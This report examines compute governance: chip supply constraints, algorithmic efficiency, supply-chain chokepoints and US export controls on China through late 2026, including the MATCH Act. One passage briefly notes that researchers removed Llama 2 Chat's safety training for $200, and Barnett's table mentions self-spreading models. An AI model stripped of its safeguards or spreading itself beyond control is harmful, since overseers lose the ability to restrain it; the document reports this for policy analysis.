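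Data is a weaker explanation for who gets left out, since it restricts the largest developers more than the smallest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter used for each token (a word or part of one) the model processes. A run of 10^27 FLOP on a model that uses a trillion parameters per token would therefore process about 170 trillion tokens. If developers increase model size and data in proportion, a run with a hundredth of the compute needs only a tenth of the text. Private data from hundreds of millions of users gives established companies an advantage, but mainly in making better products from a given amount of compute.

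### When chip supply is the limit

The tightest-step rule applies to buyers as well as factories:

chips in use = min(chips allotted, budget / cost per chip, power / power per chip)

On the GB300 figures above, each chip costs about $54,000 including its share of the site, and needs about 1.8 kilowatts including cooling. Suppose a cloud company offers 100,000 chips to a developer whose 400-megawatt site could power about 220,000. With $2 billion, the developer can afford only about 37,000 chips, so money is the limit. With $10 billion, it could afford about 185,000, so the limit is the 100,000 chips on offer. If it had $10 billion but only a 90-megawatt site, power would be the limit, and half of the 100,000 chips would sit in storage.

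The richest developers were in the middle position in 2026. Rising rental prices show that compute was scarce, but a shortage of buildings with power would also raise them. Two other facts suggest that chips were in short supply. TSMC still could not meet demand after checking that its customers' data centres had racks and electricity, and Nvidia was considering less memory per GPU so that it could make more of them. A late grid connection can still hold up a project at a particular site.

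A developer's computing power can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together use 20 per cent of the world's compute and expand it fourfold a year while the total grows threefold. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 per cent within five. After that, chip production would limit how fast they could grow.

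Capital may constrain the leading developers before chip supply does. Combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so further growth would depend more on borrowing or outside investors. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of total compute, quadrupling their compute each year would require that spending to more than double annually, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Flat spending would still add new and better chips each year, so frontier training would keep growing, but more slowly.

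## The argument that chokepoints make AI compute governable

A handful of companies supply the parts of an accelerator that are hardest to make, and few developers can get enough accelerators to train a frontier model. Many researchers conclude that a government wanting to influence AI should start with the chips. This approach, called compute governance, uses control or knowledge of AI chips and data centres to shape who develops AI and how. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by 19 authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, sets out the standard case for it.

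Proponents of compute governance compare compute with the other inputs to AI and the finished model on four properties. Compute is detectable because large training runs need large data centres: 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The fourth property is its concentrated supply chain.

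| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, but the last column helps explain the appeal of regulating chips. A finished model is software that its owner, or a thief, can copy and run elsewhere, so a government that waits until a model exists may be too late to control it.

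### Five premises

Written out step by step, the case for governing AI through chokepoints has five premises:

1. Frontier capability needs large amounts of compute.
2. Large amounts of compute need chips from a few suppliers.
3. Governments can direct those suppliers.
4. Directing the suppliers constrains the people who use chips, or reveals what they are doing.
5. The gain outweighs the cost.

The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

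Most of the argument's premises hold for some purposes and fail for others. A government may want to keep a lead over a rival, to know who is training what, or to stop some kinds of training everywhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) pursues the third goal. It proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block any training run above a set amount of compute, using mechanisms that each act on a chokepoint in the supply chain. A pause needs much stronger premises than a lead does, because a single hidden training run could defeat it.

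### Cheaper training and a moving frontier

Language models get better at predicting text as their developers add compute, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. The leading companies still spend as if it holds. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

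But developers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of g each year, a level that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

compute needed = C / gᵗ

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 for g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result falls each year. Two years after a training run of 10^27 FLOP, matching its result in 90 days would take about 36,000 H100s if g is 3, but only about 90 H100s if g is 60.

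The range is so wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The low figure covers only the first stage of training, for models released between 2012 and 2023. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Barnett works. For each test score, the analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with the least compute. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60 times a year, and the median gives 16.

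Such lines often rest on only a few models each. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the method has occasionally produced figures as absurd as 30,000 times a year. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower figure of about 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running open-weight models.

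A developer can also save compute by training on the answers of a stronger model, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a guess that this cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. When researchers used the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to teach smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a test of difficult science questions and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34, against 72 for R1. The smallest did much better in mathematics, with 84 per cent against R1's 97, so copying some narrow skills takes little compute. The leading companies could also keep their best models away from imitators.

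Developers with far fewer chips have stayed close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that the AI engineer Sebastian Raschka found leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were usually two to six months behind the best closed models when released. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337 on the index Raschka used, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

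A gap of a few months can still reflect a large shortage of compute. Researchers multiply a developer's compute by the efficiency of its methods to get its effective compute. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, and a rival always has 1/r as much, then:

lag in years = log r / log G

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, G is 50. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would then be seven months behind. If distillation cut the compute it needed to a third, r would fall to 3.3 and the lag to under four months. The lag without distillation would be eight to twelve months if efficiency instead grew two to six times a year, the slower range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites.

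The observed gaps are about this size. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The match is partly luck, because the inputs are so uncertain, but it shows why a short lag is weak evidence that compute is unimportant. Sastry and colleagues make the same point when they argue that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls over time, while the compute needed to be at the frontier rises.

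Better methods may favour whoever has the most chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The Transformer needed about 6 times less compute for the same result in tiny training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, much of the apparent progress in methods comes from using a few of them in larger training runs. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger.

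The lead can also narrow suddenly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test those cyber capabilities, so Amodei may still have been right. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new method, then the others copy it and close the gap.

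Compute therefore still determines who reaches the frontier first, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a given model is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, which makes fixed limits short-sighted. Running a model for longer on each question can make it more capable without extra training. Compute limits can also miss specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, or about 32 H100s for 90 days by the arithmetic above.

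### Nuclear goods, old chips and scattered sites

The market shares of ASML, TSMC and the three memory makers support the claim that new accelerators come from few suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain with that of nuclear technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, restricts sales of goods useful for making nuclear weapons. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield argues that if countries can restrict nuclear goods with so many makers, restricting chips should be easier.

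Belfield was also a lead author of the Sastry paper, which extends the comparison. A state needs a large, expensive plant to enrich uranium for a bomb, just as a developer needs a large, expensive data centre to train a frontier model. Inspectors have followed nuclear material from mine to plant for decades, and few countries have acquired the bomb.

The same paper lists the weak points of the analogy. Chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Someone with a bomb design still has to enrich uranium, whereas obtaining a model's weights removes the need to train it. The nuclear rules also took decades and several international crises to develop. Controlling accelerators also depends on more than the number of makers, because accelerators are ordinary commercial goods that sell in enormous quantities.

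A small number of suppliers can control new chips, but neither they nor their governments can easily recall chips already sold. A 90-day training run of 10^27 FLOP would need only about 2 per cent of the AI chips in use worldwide at the end of 2025, by the higher of Epoch AI's two estimates. Barnett therefore worries more about the absolute number of untracked chips than about their share, and thinks new production is much easier to track than chips already sold.

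How much old chips matter depends on the policy's aim. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in three years will need 125 times as much compute as one today, and a rival limited to the chips it has now will fall far behind. Under a global pause, frontier runs would stop growing, and existing chips would become more useful every year as methods improved.

Training across many sites makes a run harder to detect but does little to reduce the developer's dependence on TSMC or ASML. Chips normally have to be close together because they exchange data constantly during training. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model and combine the results only occasionally. A developer could then split the 322,000 H100s for such a run among 65 sites of about 5,000 each, all below a reporting limit of, say, 10,000, but it would still have to obtain all 322,000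 chips. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for the network traffic such training produces, but admits that a skilled adversary might hide it.

### Whose orders the suppliers follow

The governments that can direct suppliers are mainly those of the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany. One government can be enough to block a product that has no substitute. The Dutch, German or American government, for example, could in principle stop the sale of an EUV machine. Where rival suppliers are in different countries, all the governments have to agree. A ban on high-bandwidth memory would fail if the United States imposed it and South Korea did not, unless American law could also apply to the Korean companies.

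The governments that control chokepoints have different interests. When a supplier's home country restricts exports, it loses the sales and any tax on them, while much of the security benefit may go to an ally. Cutting off a large customer also gives that customer a reason to build its own supply chain, which would in time weaken the supplier countries' leverage. China, the main target of American export controls since 2022, already makes accelerators, though less advanced ones, and controls nearly all gallium production.

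A government may also find it easier to refuse a foreign buyer than to restrain companies at home. Nvidia and its allies defeated the GAIN AI Act, which would only have given American customers priority. Barnett expects AI companies to fight real limits on training at least as hard, and to gain influence as the economy comes to depend on them.

Belfield would use access to chips as an incentive to regulate frontier AI. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if their rules on frontier AI had passed an international inspection. The offer would appeal to a country with no other source of chips. It would appeal least to the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers and would have to agree to the inspections. Barnett accepts that neither is likely to agree today, but points to the START treaties, under which Washington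 and Moscow let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

### Running a model takes few chips

A government that controls the supply of chips can learn a good deal about training, because foundries have records of orders and a data centre of several hundred megawatts is hard to hide. But it cannot tell what chips are computing from where they are, and much frontier training takes place on rented chips. It would also need information from the cloud companies, which can see how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected.

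Running a trained model takes only a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes. The model can run on eight GB300 GPUs, with 195 gigabytes of weights on each. Eight of these GPUs cost about $430,000, including a share of the building. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 78,000 of them for 90 days, even at record speed. Serving many users at once takes more than eight GPUs, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 has at least 64 accelerators. Smaller open-weight models fit on one GPU.

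Changing a finished model is cheap as well. Researchers used $200 and a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had released openly. A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

Sastry and colleagues treat this as a reason to regulate training, since nobody could find every computer that runs a copy of a model. They also note that serving a popular frontier model to thousands of users still takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres. Chokepoints can therefore limit how widely a company or a state uses AI, but they can't stop a small group from running one copy of a released or stolen model.

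If most of the danger came from such copies, governments would have to act on the models themselves, which has proved unpopular. In July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese companies of illicit distillation and hinted that it might ban American firms from using their models. Within about a week, 235 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

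### What control would cost

Defenders of compute governance respond to concerns about its burden by proposing narrow rules. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Rules limited to those chips would leave phones, games consoles and nearly all businesses unaffected. When the paper appeared, renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP cost at least $100 million, more than any university laboratory could pay.

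The rules may not stay this narrow. More models pass 10^26 FLOP every year, so a fixed limit covers more and more developers. Belfield expects governments to raise the limit over time so that it covers only the largest runs. Barnett argues that it may have to fall, because better methods will let developers build dangerous models with less compute. Raising the limit suits a government that is concerned with the leading developers, and it keeps the regulatory burden modest. A government that wants to prevent anyone from obtaining a certain capability has to lower the limit, which makes its rules more intrusive every year.

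Even narrow rules have other drawbacks. Chipmakers lose sales that would have paid for research, and those sales may go to foreign competitors. Much of computing's growth came from people who could try things without asking permission. A regulator that knew every company's chips and training plans would be a prime target for spies, and attackers could gain control of a switch that turns chips off remotely. Controls by country deny chips to hospitals and universities as well as armies, and many of the countries with the least compute have no say in the rules.

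Whether the gain outweighs all this depends mostly on how much harm one expects from frontier AI, and measuring the supply chain can't settle that disagreement. Someone who thinks a future model could help cause a catastrophe may accept a great deal of lost revenue for a year's delay, while someone who doubts it will see mainly protectionism and a loss of freedom.

### How governments could lose the option

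Barnett tries to avoid the disagreement by asking only whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it had become too dangerous. The answer assumes a plan in which states would ban training above a limit, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check on one another. Barnett then lists fifteen ways the plan could become impractical and rates how hard each would be to undo.

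| What could go wrong | Examples | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lose track of hardware | Chips spread too widely; new factories escape tracking | Difficult |
| | Users defeat the monitoring | Possible |
| Limits on training stop working | Training across many sites; failure of research restrictions | Difficult |
| | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer running | Almost impossible |
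| Dangerous models exist | Somebody develops one, releases it, or releases one that can spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Politics prevents action | Society depends on AI; the world order changes | Difficult |
| | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | Possible |

The dangers reinforce one another. Faster algorithmic progress makes every untracked chip more useful, and a model that could automate AI research might speed up that progress without new chips. Barnett also sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do until it has been trained, so governments may pass that point without realising it until later. Barnett advises acting early by tracking chips, steering small buyers towards cloud services and keeping the chip supply chain concentrated.

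This avoids less of the disagreement than it seems to, because preserving an option has drawbacks. Steering small buyers to the cloud, for example, would make them more dependent on a few American companies. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if governments are reasonably likely to want the option and the measures would preserve it. But the table does show that chokepoints are only part of the problem, since most of the losses that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse involve methods and models, which spread without passing through a factory.

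### How long each premise may last

The premise that new accelerators depend on a few suppliers is the most secure of the five. Even TSMC allows five to seven years to develop a new manufacturing process and bring it to full output, and a newcomer would take longer. The premise that frontier models need large amounts of compute is nearly as secure for now, but it could stop being true without warning. Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much weaker if scaling stops bringing worthwhile gains, or if algorithms or decentralized training improve greatly.

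Governments have strong formal power over suppliers, but an election, a quarrel between allies or a treaty could change that. Controlling supply already does little to stop people from running a model once its weights are public.

How long a government can keep a particular capability scarce depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows how long it would take before a fixed stock of H100s could train, in 90 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today.

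| Yearly gain in efficiency | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 10 months | 1.4 years |

Better chips would shorten these times, and if the model's weights were released or stolen, the wait would end at once. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does. They suggest that society use the delay, and the large amounts of compute that governments can still oversee, to build defences against the capabilities smaller developers will later have.

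## Denying access through export controls

Export controls are the most direct way governments have used the chokepoints in chipmaking. They require a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad, and a government denies access by refusing the licence. Since 2019 the United States has imposed a long series of these controls on China. The Netherlands and Japan have added narrower ones, partly under American pressure.

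### Machines, chips and rented computing

A Chinese AI developer can buy foreign accelerators, buy accelerators that a Chinese foundry makes with foreign machines, or rent time on accelerators in another country. Closing one route makes the others more valuable, so a country that wants to limit China's compute has to watch all of them.

How quickly a denial takes effect depends on what is denied. A data centre can cut off a customer within a day, leaving the customer with no hardware, whereas developers and fabs can keep using the accelerators and machines they already own. Denying HBM holds back the accelerators that Chinese companies design, unless a Chinese memory maker can supply a substitute. Machines are the hardest of these goods to obtain under a ban, since ASML installs each EUV machine itself. Accelerators are easier to obtain because they are small, numerous and easy to resell.

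### How American law reaches foreign goods

Most of these goods come from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. The United States claims authority over them based on either the American parts they contain or how they were made. The second method is called the foreign direct product rule.

Under that rule, a foreign-made item needs an American licence if it meets a product test and is going to a restricted destination or company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out the product test for chipmaking tools. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A tool meets the test if any of these is true:

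- Its maker produced it directly with certain American technology or software.
- It came from a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology.
- It contains a component, such as a chip, that came from a plant of that kind.

TSMC's fabs rely on American tools, so its chips can fall under American law even when it makes them in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The first Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule this way against Huawei in 2020, and Huawei lost TSMC as its foundry. The same reasoning could apply to memory made in South Korea.

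Dutch and Japanese machines meet the test because they contain chips, and BIS presumes that every chip was made with at least one American tool. An etching machine that Tokyo Electron designed and assembled in Japan could therefore need an American licence because of a single controller chip.

The United States has so far not fully used this power against its closest allies. The 2024 rule exempts many sales from countries that belong to international export-control groups and have the authority to control the key tools themselves. These countries include the Netherlands and Japan, so exports by ASML and Tokyo Electron fall mainly under Dutch and Japanese controls.

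Those governments have less freedom to act alone. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that neither can impose controls on goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports with military uses. The limit has been looser in practice, since both countries restricted chipmaking tools in 2023. But they would rather act with others than lose sales by acting alone.

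### From one machine in 2019 to the rules of 2024

The first important refusal came in 2019, when the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Washington could not block the sale itself because the machine had too little American content. The opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister. American officials shared an intelligence assessment, the Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

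The American rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and the tools and parts for making such chips. They also limited how Americans could help Chinese firms produce the chips. BIS cited China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons.

Until October 2023, Nvidia could sell fast chips to China if it slowed the connections between them. BIS ended this by replacing its limit on connection speed with one on performance density, a chip's computing power divided by its die area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that the new rules extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop goods reaching China through third parties, and covered more tools for making chips below 16 nm.

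In 2023 the Dutch government also began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines, the NXT:2000 series and later. That October, the United States claimed authority over two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained some American parts. ASML then struggled to get licences from two governments at once, until the Dutch adopted the American wording in September 2024 and took over the licensing, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports. The Dutch acted only after Washington had restricted the two models on its own, though Amuse on X treats their decision as proof that allies will align without a deadline from Congress.

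In December 2024 BIS added HBM to the list of controlled goods and extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. According to CSIS (2025), it also put 140 more companies on the Entity List of foreign organisations that sellers may not supply without a licence.

The same rules changed the definition of an advanced memory chip. Chinese fabs that make chips meeting this definition face the strictest tool controls. The old definition set an 18 nm limit on the width of a chip's finest lines, but manufacturers could store more data without crossing it by arranging memory cells more compactly or stacking them. A DRAM chip now counts as advanced if each cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres, or if the chip or stack holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Stacking increases the data held per square millimetre, so the definition now covers HBM.

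### The H20 and H200

The second Trump administration has been less consistent. In May 2025 it dropped the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. At the same time, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators could break American law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

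The US government reversed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The government would receive a 25 per cent fee. Pillsbury (2026) reports that on 15 January 2026 BIS moved licence applications for such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

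The H100 has needed a licence for export to China since 2022. The H200 has the same rated computing power and more memory. Nvidia was allowed to sell H200s to China under licence, but it had stopped doing so by late 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

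### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

Chinese companies, unable to buy the best accelerators, could still rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the seller knows is giving certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). It applies to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in any of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. TPP is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second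 on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit sooner, as figures in a National Law Review (2026) article show.

| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a very small cluster by frontier standards. At the prices and power use given earlier, 758 H100s cost about $19 million and need about one megawatt. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/400 of a training run of 10^27. The low limit makes it harder to assemble a large run from many small rentals, and the rule also adds together data centres that share work. But it also covers many customers who are far from the frontier. The diffusion rule would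 have let a customer import more than twice as much a year without a licence.

Sellers must collect evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. A second National Law Review (2026) article explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to a restricted customer. Data centres that were already renting chips to restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

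The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies that report their shipments each month. Another part tightens the checks that foundries and packaging companies must make on chip designers.

These restrictions still leave some openings. BIS will consider licences case by case, and it exempts data centres that run only systems for recommending products or content. The new data-centre control does not cover chips inside the United States, so by its terms a Chinese company could still rent compute there.

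The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, which Congress has not done. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS nonetheless maintains that a 2023 control already covered chips exported for a data centre that mainly served a restricted company, and has invited companies that broke that control to report themselves.

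### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would apply the same legal reach to machines. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. That month, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reported that the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to every buyer in China. It would also write into law restrictions on the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei. A future president could not lift those restrictions alone.

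Servicing would change the most. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, and they keep full-time staff there to replace parts and recalibrate machines. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap, and American firms consider it unfair competition.

The Senate text gives the government 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. According to Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026), the Commerce Department must then impose the controls itself on the companies of any ally that has not adopted them, if diplomacy is exhausted and further delay would harm American security. The House version allows 240 days from the start, so the longest possible wait is the same.

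The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the Netherlands was working to stop it, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML is based. Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* reports that Sjoerdsma won the support of the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, on 30 November. Šefčovič said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in ASML dispute with US* reports that France and Ireland also backed the Dutch, but that France did not want to commit itself while the bill was still before Congress. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

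Jetten may be too late to change the text. Eastland reported on 4 December that leaders of both houses had approved adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. Negotiators softened the servicing provision, so toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often the government grants permission. The earlier Senate text called for a policy of refusing it.

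Two related bills are in the same package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access, which could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.

### What China makes with the machines it has

SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses DUV machines to make the dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, including the Ascend 950. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026), industry insiders put the yield at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80 per cent. SMIC therefore needs twice as many wafers as it would at the usual yield to make the same number of working dies, and each wafer also needs extra exposures. In the simple yield model used earlier,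 a 40 per cent yield corresponds to about four times as many defects per die as an 80 per cent yield.

China has made up for some of this by buying more machines. Its fabs have at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate, more than double the number at the end of 2023. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge* reports a congressional committee's finding that Chinese chip companies bought $38 billion of advanced equipment from all toolmakers in a single year. Only some of those machines make AI chips, since the same equipment also makes chips for cars and appliances.

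Opinions differ on how much further DUV can take China. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that Chinese companies could use it to make chips at 7 nm, 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, but that the results would get worse and make no economic sense. David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, now believes Chinese companies cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Both views suggest that the EUV refusal has worked, in that Chinese accelerators remain costly and scarce. Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, including chips it makes itself, is consistent with this. But the refusal has not stopped China from making accelerators, and a government willing to subsidise poor yields can keep production going.

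The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC prepared for a ban by stockpiling enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). A ban on new sales would therefore do little to slow their growth before about 2029. CXMT matters more for AI because it makes DRAM, the memory used in HBM, which Chinese accelerator designers can no longer legally buy from the three leading suppliers.

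### Chinese developers and foreign compute

Moonshot shows how a chip shortage affects a company that can otherwise compete. Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, because it lacked the compute to serve them.

In August, Moonshot AI signed contracts to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The contracts valued each server at 13.5 million yuan, roughly 350 per cent above the going rate in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, the 256 chips have a combined TPP of 13.8 million. Under the November rule, even a rental this small would need a licence if the servers are in one data centre outside China.

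Moonshot rents the compute it trains on and prefers foreign providers. According to the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, the company expects that data centres in China could not make up the shortfall if it lost those providers entirely. The gap between its major releases could then grow from about six months (July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026) to a year or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

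The same report also attributes the delays to American developers getting better at preventing distillation of their models, so Moonshot has turned to models from Google and Meta. The same safeguards have helped delay a model of about 3 trillion parameters from Z.AI, another Chinese developer, and one source said the new rule could delay it further. In the meantime, Z.AI has released a model a quarter of that size that it says performs as well as much larger ones. A slowdown at Chinese companies in 2027 would therefore be only partial evidence that export controls work.

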